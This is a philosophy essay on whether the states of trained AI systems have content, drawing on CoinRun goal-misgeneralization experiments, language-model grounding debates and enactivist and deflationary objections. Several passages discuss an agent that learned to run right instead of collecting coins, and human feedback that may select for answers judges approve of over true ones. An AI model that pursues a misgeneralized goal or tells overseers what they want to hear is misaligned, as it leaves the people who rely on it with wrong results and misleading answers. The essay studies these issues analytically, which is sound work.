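Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still handled enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

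Success rates can hide this behaviour, because an agent that runs right will often bump into the coin. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. However, Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

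To compare theories of content, suppose that some pattern of activity in the network, G, makes the agent move right. No one isolated such a state in these experiments. The network had no memory, so G would have to depend on what was on the screen at that moment, and it may not stand in for anything.

| Theory | What G means | Is G wrong when the agent has passed the coin? |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan, Shea | The coin is to the right | Yes |
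| Dretske | Not settled between the coin and the end of the level | Not settled |
| Neander | Whatever on the screen triggers G, perhaps a clear path, is present | No |
| Bergman | Several of these at once | In some respects |
| Deployment functions | The coin is to the right, if people use the agent to collect coins | Yes |

During training, the coin and the end of the level always went together, like flies and small, dark, moving things in Fodor's version of the frog case. But the training program rewarded the agent only for touching the coin, not for reaching the wall. That gives Millikan and Shea a reason to choose the coin as the content, since running right was rewarded only because it led to the coin. Dretske's theory has more trouble choosing because G indicated the coin and the end of the level equally reliably in training.

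Experiments can partly settle whether the agent made a mistake or pursued a different goal. An agent that seeks coins but wrongly registers them as being at the end of the level would run right, and so would an agent that just heads right. The two should behave differently when a coin is in plain view, and when they reach the end and find no coin there. Langosco and colleagues tested the second case by making the wall at the end permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going through it every time. Unlike a displaced desert ant, which searches around the place where its nest should be, the agent did not linger where the coin should have been. Together with its indifference to coins along the way, this is good evidence that it was heading right and not looking for a coin in the wrong place.

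The clearest mistake was in another part of the system, a "critic" network that estimates during training how much reward is still to come. The part that chooses actions learns from these estimates. Langosco and colleagues compared the estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels and found that they were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. At an empty wall, the critic was therefore predicting a reward that would not come. Most functional theories should count this as an error, because training corrects the critic by comparing its estimates with actual rewards. But this error can't explain why the agent ran through the wall, because the estimates were highest just before the wall.

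Langosco and colleagues infer a goal from behaviour. By their formal definition, the test is whether the agent's path is more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is following some arbitrary rule. In Butlin's sense, a goal comes from the kind of training that produced the agent, so this agent's goal was to get more reward, which it did badly in the new levels. Butlin says this sense of "goal" isn't meant to capture what makes an animal's behaviour goal-directed rather than habitual. So both descriptions can be true of an agent that training selected for getting coins and that learned to run right.

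Agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. On Neander's theory, the extra variety in training gave the agent's guiding state a new content, whereas on Millikan's, the state was about the coin all along and the agent became better at detecting it.

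The reward rule alone isn't enough to predict how an agent will generalise. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward rule required both the colour and the shape, so it gives no reason to expect a preference for colour.

### Are a language model's states only about text?

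Language models raise the same question on a larger scale. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how the lists of numbers inside a model could be about things in the world, and not just related to other numbers, without depending on the meanings that human readers supply. They call this the vector grounding problem, after the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's "symbol grounding problem". Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each unknown symbol leads only to more unknown symbols.

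Emily Bender and Alexander Koller give a well-known argument that models are in the same position. They imagine two castaways on neighbouring islands who exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the castaways. It may answer a message about coconuts sensibly, but it has never connected any signal with a coconut.

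Butlin's *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that language models perform only linguistic tasks, so nothing gives them the function of representing objects beyond language. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, adds that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that evolved to feed and flee, and that it loses that credibility when applied to systems selected for producing adequate language.

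Some philosophers focus on the text that models produce rather than their internal states. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meanings, and that models lack such intentions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that the designers' intentions can supply the meaning. Neither position settles what the internal states represent, since a state could be about Paris, or fail to be, whether or not the word "Paris" in the output meant anything.

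A language model's states could be about the world even though the model has no direct contact with it. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people write about the world, so patterns in their text carry information about it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) likewise argues that if a model's states refer to things, it is because people's own references have left patterns in language that training can preserve. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, doubts that words correlate tightly enough with things, because people constantly talk about things that are absent, past or imaginary. This objection is strong for passing facts, such as whether a coconut is nearby, but weaker for lasting ones, such as that coconuts grow on palms, which text can reveal wherever the writer was. Carrying information is not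 enough for representation, however, so the dispute depends mainly on what training selects for.

### What prediction selects for

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model's loss on each token is $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability it gave the actual next token. Suppose that 80% of the texts containing "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 20% with "Sydney". A model that assigns those probabilities has an average loss of about 0.72 bits, while a model that gives "Canberra" 99% and "Sydney" 1% has an average loss of about 1.34 bits. Training would therefore push the second model, which is more truthful, to give the common mistake "Sydney" a higher probability.

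Williams therefore holds that a model with only this training has the task of producing probable text, not true text. But a task concerned only with text can still require states about the world, just as someone whose job is to predict tomorrow's headlines may do it by following events. A model could represent a country's real capital and adjust its answer when the context suggests a poorly informed writer, or it could rely only on which names tend to occur together.

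Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that prediction alone can favour states about the world, at least in limited domains. The same situation can be described in many different ways, so tracking the situation can be more efficient for predicting text than memorising sentences. Their main example is Othello-GPT, whose states helped it predict moves because they matched the position of the discs. They concede that games have fixed pieces and exact rules, and that ordinary text is much messier.

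In Othello, many different lists of moves lead to the same position, and predicting the next legal move depends on what those lists have in common. This supports saying that the state is about the position, though even here one could describe it as being about the list of moves. It doesn't make the state about a physical board, since the training games didn't need one.

### Do matches with the world do any work?

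Language models' internal states often mirror the world's structure. Williams discusses a study in which words for similar colours produced similar activity in models that had received only text. In another, a linear probe could read the locations of places and the dates of events from a model's internal activity. However, such matches could be by-products of learning how people use words. If people use "turquoise" and "navy" in similar contexts, a model could copy that pattern and so end up with states that match the similarity between the colours, without using the match.

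Following Shea, Williams asks whether the model's later processing responds to the relations among its states, and whether the match with the world explains its success. Jack Merullo and colleagues provide some evidence on the first question. They found that a model answered a question about Poland's capital by adding a list of numbers to its internal values, which turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". When they added the same list while the model was processing "China", it tended to produce "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and often it only made the right city more likely. The result also doesn't show whether the model uses a relation between countries and their capitals or one between words that people write together.

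Yida Chen and colleagues came closer to testing whether the match with the world matters. They used probes to find directions in two models' activity that corresponded to latitude and longitude. Pushing the activity for a city away from its true coordinates made the models' answers about which country the city was in much less accurate. Pushing it towards the true coordinates improved accuracy only slightly. Williams notes that these models had been trained only to predict text, so the researchers should have measured whether answers became more or less probable as text, not whether they were true. Williams also notes that they didn't compare the effect with that of disturbing a match with word statistics.

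### What feedback and tasks add

After learning to predict text, most chatbots go through further training. People compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to make the preferred answers more likely. If they prefer true answers, training selects internal states because they help the model's answers match the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as the clearest way for a language model's states to acquire functions that involve the world.

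Williams illustrates the difference with an imaginary case in which Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news hardly spreads and most people go on writing "Warsaw". A model that nobody has retrained also keeps answering "Warsaw". It has succeeded if its task is to produce probable text, but failed if feedback has given it the task of answering truthfully.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that this further training is a fairly marginal procedure and doesn't explain why language models are so impressive, so it would be odd if it made the difference between having content and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having content, since simple animals can have states with content and a system could in principle produce impressive output without any. The reply is fair, but it commits them to saying that a small amount of training can give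 a state a new kind of content even if the state hardly changes.

A more serious difficulty is that the feedback depends on what the judges believe. If they think Sydney is the capital of Australia, they will reward "Sydney". Williams argues that prediction training doesn't select for truth because it wouldn't penalise a false but probable continuation. By the same reasoning, feedback doesn't select for truth, because it wouldn't penalise a falsehood that the judges accept. The model's states might then be about what people will approve of. Millikan could reply that approval is only a means, since developers use judges to get true answers. But that reply relies on the developers' purposes, and the training signal itself doesn't distinguish truth from approval.

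Training on practical tasks can avoid this difficulty, because whether a robot picks up a cup doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss systems such as RT-2, which learns to turn images and instructions into a robot's movements. Success at these tasks depends directly on objects, so training can select for states that track them. Connecting a model to a robot is not enough. In SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never change the model's weights. Training on images is not enough either. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this gives its states any function beyond the matching.

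### Evidence for one content over another

Williams proposes an experiment that could distinguish a representation of facts from one of word statistics. Text may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. A researcher could adjust a model's internal values so that countries match their capitals more closely, then separately so that they match the cities most often mentioned with them. If the first adjustment improves performance more at some layer, that is evidence that the model uses a representation of capitals. Performance here has to mean giving probable continuations if the model was trained only on prediction, or true answers if it was trained to be truthful.

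A similar comparison could help to distinguish states about truth from states about approval. Researchers could choose questions that human judges tend to get wrong but that the model has enough information to answer, and look for a state that affects its answers. The state is more plausibly about the facts if it follows them even when the model gives the popular answer, and more plausibly about approval if it changes with the expected judge's beliefs while the facts stay the same.

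In CoinRun, researchers could change the coin, the wall and the open path separately and record which of them alters G. They could also edit the network's activity to match what it would be if a coin were on the left. If the agent turned back, it would have a state that guides it towards coins, and its usual run to the right would look more like a mistake about where the coin is. If it kept running right, that would be further evidence that it was not seeking coins.

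These experiments can show what a state responds to and how the system uses it, but not whether the state has a history of selection, because a trained model and its accidental twin would give identical results. If content depends on training, researchers would also need the training records to tell which of the two had states about anything.

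## What do functional accounts of content leave unexplained?

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin defend a radical form of enactivism, which treats the mind as an organism's active engagement with its surroundings. They hold that simple minds have no content. They could accept training records showing that a network kept an internal state because the state helped it collect coins, and still deny that the state is true or false. If they are right, there is no correct answer to what the frog's signal or the ant's home vector is about.

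### The hard problem of content

The "hard problem of content", as Hutto and Myin call it, is to explain how a state can be true or false in terms natural science could accept. Mann and Pain (2021) set out Hutto and Myin's argument and reply to it in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*. Hutto and Myin grant that features of the world reliably cause many internal states, that these states affect behaviour, and that selection favoured them for both reasons. But they think such a state functions only to guide the organism, not to present things as being a certain way. The review *Radicalizing Enactivism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises their point that a correspondence, however reliable, explains only when a state occurs, not what it means.

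In *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin replace content in basic cognition with "Ur-intentionality", a directedness without truth conditions. On this view, a displaced ant's vector directs it at the nest and fails to get it there, but the vector isn't false. Content arises only with social practices such as making claims. Hutto and Myin count it as an advantage that nobody then has to solve the hard problem of content for basic cognition.

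Mann and Pain agree that a correlation doesn't become a truth condition just because something has the function of maintaining it. They accept this may be a problem for Dretske and Neander, but not for Millikan, whose theory doesn't start from correlations. On her theory, the way the ant uses its vector determines which situation the vector has to match, even for a single vector on a single day. Suppose cold garbles an ant's vector, and an experimenter then happens to put the ant down at a spot from which the garbled vector leads home. The vector is correct by luck, although nothing made it correlate with the nest.

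Hutto and Myin can accept that the vector has to match the nest's position for the ant to succeed, but decline to call this match a truth condition. Mann and Pain worry that the dispute is then only about words, and ask critics to say what else a truth condition requires. Hutto and Myin's answer is that real content represents a thing under one description rather than another. Someone can believe that the evening star is bright without believing that the morning star is, because they don't know that both are Venus. Selection can't separate the two descriptions, since anything that helped an animal deal with the evening star also helped it deal with the morning star.

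Mann and Pain reply that teleosemantics doesn't have to meet this demand, because it is a theory of which thing a state is about. Millikan explains such cases without adding descriptions to the content. For example, a stargazer might have two internal states for one planet and not have connected them. This approach seems enough for the ant, which can surely be wrong about where its nest is without thinking of the nest under a description. For human beliefs, the approach leaves much more of the explanation to the vehicles, the internal states that carry the content.

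In *Representation and Mental Representation*, Rupert replies instead that scientists may stipulate a relation, call it content, and test whether models that use it explain intelligent behaviour. On this view, Hutto and Myin's assertion that "Bits of the world do not indicate other bits of the world" is an objection only if the models fail. Rupert admits that the stipulated relation must keep some connection with what people ordinarily mean by representation. The relation must also contribute to the models' explanations, and Frances Egan doubts that it does.

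### Is content only a gloss?

Egan thinks that brains contain vehicles, but that their content isn't part of what explains behaviour. In *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), she argues that aboutness is not a special relation between a state and a thing, that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and that people always attribute content for some practical purpose. A computational theory, on her account, pairs physical states with the inputs and outputs of a mathematical function (*Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*). If a device adds, we can pair its states with numbers so that the states for 2 and 3 lead to the state for 5. The pairing describes how the device's states cause one another.

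A theory of vision might similarly describe a mechanism that computes how sharply light intensity changes across an image. The theory also needs what Egan calls an ecological component, facts about the normal environment, such as that sharp changes usually come from the edges of objects. Together, these two parts explain why the animal succeeds. Saying that a state represents an edge is a "gloss", an informal description that lets us classify the mechanism's runs as accurate or mistaken.

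Egan's approach explains the displaced ant's error well without appealing to a false representation. The ant's vector normally matches the way home because nests stay put and nobody carries the ants. When an experimenter carries an ant, the second condition no longer holds, so the ant ends up in the wrong place.

Egan also thinks that the choice of content depends on the explainer's interests. Someone who studies the frog's place in its environment may interpret its signal as "fly", someone interested in its survival as "food", and someone interested in how it catches prey as "small, dark, moving thing". Egan argues in *Content is pragmatic* that even Shea's theory yields a definite content only by relying on such interests.

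Shea answers with the example of a rat that sets off from a certain place in a maze and finds food. A place cell fires there, but its firing also correlates with a black dot on the floor. The rat's location, unlike the dot, helped cause its success, because the route leads to food only from there. The dot helps explain the success only if we add that it makes the rat likely to be at that location. So the cell represents the location, regardless of anyone's interests. Similarly, the frog's signal doesn't represent the fly's being black, because that isn't what feeds the frog. Shea concedes that the causal facts may not settle whether the signal means "fly" or "flying nutritious object".

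Shea also argues that correlations can explain how an animal reliably brings about a result, but not why that result counts as a success. The ant's steering works just as well when it leads to an empty patch of salt as when it leads home. Getting home counts as the success because ants kept steering this way as a result of getting home.

On Dretske's account, as Rupert summarises it, content explains why a brain state came to cause a particular behaviour. An opera singer's note may shatter a glass whatever the words mean, and a brain state likewise moves muscles through its physical properties. But suppose a state in a farmhand's brain leads to fetching a milking stool rather than a saddle. It came to have this effect because it occurred when cows were present and fetching the stool was useful. Dretske calls the presence of cows a "structuring cause" because it explains why the state is connected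 to that behaviour, even though it doesn't set off today's movement.

These replies are strong against the claim that content depends on our interests. They are weaker against the claim that explanations can do without content, because Egan can add the history of cows and rewards to the explanation without calling any of it content. Whether that leaves anything out depends on whether content is more than such causal facts, and Shea thinks it consists in them.

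Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that Egan's position is unstable. They find it hard to combine real vehicles with content that depends on our purposes, because neuroscientists find vehicles by looking for activity that correlates with a supposed content. Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that neuroscientists look for correlations with something such as a feature of a stimulus, which helps to determine content but isn't itself content. A provisional guess about content can guide the search without being part of the finished theory.

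*Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (Orlandi, 2026), a review of Egan's book, raises a better objection. The same pressure gauge can serve as an altimeter in one setting and measure a tyre's pressure in another, and it still measures something in each. Similarly, a toad's state could have had a different content in another animal and still have a real content in the toad. Our failure to specify that content exactly wouldn't show that the state has none.

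### Tomorrow, unicorns, quarks and democracy

New Books Network's *Deflating Mental Representation* introduces Egan's book with the puzzle of how we can think about Aristotle or unicorns when we have no causal contact with them. Egan can easily explain thoughts about unicorns, because if aboutness isn't a relation, such thoughts don't require unicorns to exist. Theories that base content on past success have more difficulty, since neither future events nor unicorns have contributed to any past success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the weightiest objection to those theories.

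Quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons, raise the opposite problem because they are everywhere. Millikan's interpreters excluded oxygen from the content of the honeybee's dance because bees have the oxygen they need whether or not any bee dances. By the same reasoning, no physicist's thought could be about quarks.

Millikan's main resource is the derived function, which a new thing gets from whatever produces it, as a chameleon's new shade of brown does.

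Learning can work the same way. If selection favoured a mechanism for learning to recognise faces, then the mechanism acquires the function of recognising your neighbour when it learns her face, even though she played no part in human evolution.

Functional accounts explain thoughts about tomorrow fairly well. Suppose people kept a way of planning because plans made on one day suited the next. On Monday, "the next day" referred to Tuesday, and today it refers to tomorrow. The relation between the thought and the day stays the same, just as the rule for reading bee dances stays the same when the nectar moves. So a thought that it will rain tomorrow can have a correctness condition even though tomorrow did not cause it.

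A functional account has to explain the concept of a unicorn as a combination of simpler concepts. Suppose someone has learned the concepts of a horse and a horn, and combines concepts in ways that proved useful for thinking about white horses and horned goats. Combining these two concepts in the same way gives the concept of a horse with a horn. Nothing fits that concept, so the thought that there is a unicorn in the garden is false, which is the correct result. This explanation works only if the simpler concepts already have content.

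It also fits awkwardly with Millikan's own account of concepts, on which a concept is about whatever the learning mechanism has acquired the function of recognising, regardless of how the thinker describes it. A child who takes a picture book literally may learn "unicorn" in the same way as "zebra", without building it from other concepts. Since there are no unicorns to recognise, the child's concept seems to have no content, rather than a content that nothing fits.

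The concepts of quarks and democracy are even harder to explain. A physicist can think of quarks as things that make up protons and carry a fraction of an electron's charge. We might learn what "make up" means from bricks and walls, but "charge" needs its own account, and so does whatever that account relies on. People who agree about which countries are democracies may disagree about how to define democracy, so it is unclear which simpler concepts would combine to form that concept.

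Millikan also allows cultural selection to create functions. Perhaps people kept using the word "democracy" because it helped them to recognise and discuss a certain kind of government. But the word may also have survived because it flatters governments, and the theory would have to explain why that effect doesn't fix the word's content. Defenders can fairly say that no rival theory based on natural science has yet explained how we think about democracy, or even about ordinary artefacts such as carburettors.

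### Can a useful state be wrong every time?

A representation that recombines concepts can be useful even if it is always false. People who believe that a demon lives in a swamp may stay away and so avoid malaria. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) argues that simpler states might also be useful but always false, and that theories such as Dretske's and Millikan's wrongly rule this out.

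Mendelovici compares such states to a bad exam. The SAT, an American university admissions test, may give a student much the same score each time and still be poor at measuring what it is meant to measure. The main example is colour, which some philosophers think physical objects don't really have. If they are right, everyone who sees a ripe tomato as red is mistaken, and will be mistaken in the same way next time. The mistake would still be useful, because if your car always looks red to you, you can find it in a car park by looking for something red.

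On a teleosemantic theory, colour experience can't be wrong in this way. Suppose ripe fruit reflects light in a certain pattern, this pattern causes a visual state, and the state helped our ancestors find fruit. The theory gives the state a content that was true when it helped them, such as "the pattern is present" or "the fruit is ripe", so the state was often true.

In *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, Mendelovici (2016) allows for a temporary exception. If what a state represents disappears and something else starts to trigger the state, the state will be false every time. But if it is still useful, selection will start to preserve it for its new use, and in later generations it will be true. The theory therefore excludes what Mendelovici calls clean cases, in which a state is always false yet remains useful, stable over generations and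 firmly connected to its cause. The beavers' alarm isn't a clean case, because one splash in ten was genuine and those splashes explain why beavers still dive.

Haugeland made a related claim about whole species, which Mann and Pain discuss. Imagine birds that avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. A quirk of their vision makes them also avoid edible butterflies with red and green stripes. Haugeland denied that the birds mistake the stripes for yellow, since every normal bird responds this way and nothing in their biology makes yellow the target. But their history does seem to make yellow the target, because avoiding yellow butterflies saved birds from poison, while avoiding striped ones only deprived them of food. So teleosemantics can allow a whole species to mistake stripes for yellow, as long as the state is sometimes correct about something else.

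Artiga concedes that teleosemantics excludes clean cases but denies that this is a problem. Those who think colour experience represents something that tomatoes lack usually appeal to the way red looks, and a teleosemanticist can reply that the look of an experience doesn't reveal its content. The theory still has a drawback, because together with the usefulness of colour vision it would imply that tomatoes often have the property we see them as having, before anyone had considered the physics of tomatoes. Mendelovici thinks a theory of representation shouldn't settle that question, though her argument doesn't establish that any clean cases exist.

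### How does representing begin?

Teleosemantic theories usually start with a system in which some states already guide behaviour. In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), Wu argued that these theories therefore can't explain how a physical system first comes to represent anything. By Wu's definition, representations stand for something, are used by the system in a way that depends on what they stand for, and can be wrong by the system's own standards. Wu agrees that natural selection doesn't presuppose representation. But teleosemantics applies only to states with the right sort of use, and Wu thinks that a system which uses its states in that way already represents. Explaining the origin of that use with the same concepts would presuppose representation again. Calling the use innate only moves the question back to the organism's ancestors.

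One might reply that every explanation has to stop somewhere. Wu answers that geneticists could take genes for granted when explaining heredity, but nobody could explain the first replicator by appealing to replication. A theory of how representing begins would have to describe the earlier system without assuming that it represents, and explain how a representing system arose from it.

Millikan's theory seems able to explain how very simple states get content without assuming that something is already used as a representation. Suppose that a mutation connects a receptor in a bacterium to its swimming, so that it keeps going straight when a nutrient touches the receptor. At first, the connection has no function and the receptor's state has no content. The bacterium's descendants find more food, and after some generations the connection is there *because* it led earlier bacteria to food. On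 Millikan's theory, the state now has content. The first bacterium needed only a chemical change that affected how it swam, and didn't have to use anything as a representation.

Wu could object that the bacterium responds to the chemistry of its internal state and not to what the state is about, but that would reopen Burge's question of whether bacteria represent anything. It wouldn't show that Millikan's explanation is circular. Wu's argument is more persuasive about states that support inference and reasoning about what might have been. None of these theories explains step by step how a lineage that swam towards food evolved the ability to reason. Wu presents the argument as a diagnosis of this gap and doesn't claim that the theories are wrong about what determines content.

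Wu thinks language models make the question pressing because they perform well without clearly having made the transition. Wu's evidence for doubting that they have made it comes from tests of models from 2024 or earlier, which newer models have long surpassed, but Wu says the philosophical argument doesn't depend on that evidence.

### Belief, understanding and consciousness

A system can have a stand-in with a definite content and still not believe anything. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes between concepts, propositions and attitudes, all of which researchers might find inside an AI system. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "it is raining". An attitude is a way of relating to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or supposing it for the sake of argument.

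We can know which concepts are active in a system without knowing which proposition they form. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. We can also know the proposition without knowing the system's attitude toward it, because a system that represents a war starting may believe that one has started or aim to start one. When researchers amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude, they showed that a concept could affect what the model wrote, but not that the model believed anything about the bridge. The switch in the T-maze robot is similarly ambiguous. It could be a record that the reward is on the left or an instruction to turn left, and the robot doesn't use it for anything else that would distinguish the two.

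Beliefs also last when inactive. Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers suggests that a neural network would have such lasting attitudes in its weights and active ones in its momentary activity. A stand-in that exists only while the network is steering towards something is therefore more like a passing judgement than a lasting belief.

People usually regard beliefs as mental states, so attributing them to an AI system suggests that it has a mind. Chalmers avoids this by introducing "generalized propositional attitudes", which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat can have them, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70. This lets researchers study a system's goals and its model of the world without first deciding whether it has a mind. But because thermostats can have these attitudes, finding them in a system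 is not evidence that it has a mind.

Understanding requires more than a single use of a state. Someone who understood that the reward was on the left could infer that the right arm was empty, or work out where the reward would have been if the light had been on the other side. The robot cannot use its switch to draw either conclusion.

Teleosemanticists disagree about how content relates to consciousness. Dretske explained experience as a form of representation, so that what it is like to see red depends on what the visual state has the function of indicating. On that view, Swampman has no experiences when he first appears. But Dretske did not treat every representation as conscious. A fuel gauge, for example, has the function of indicating how much petrol is left but has no experiences.

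Neander and Papineau separate consciousness from content, so they can allow that Swampman is conscious from the start. But they have to explain why experience seems to present the world if it can occur without content. Dretske can readily explain this, but he has to accept that two physically identical brains could differ in whether they are conscious.

The disagreement also affects what we could learn from training records about a network and its accidental twin. If Dretske's approach extends to networks, training history could matter to whether either has experiences. If Neander and Papineau are right, we might learn from the records which network has states with content without learning whether either is conscious.
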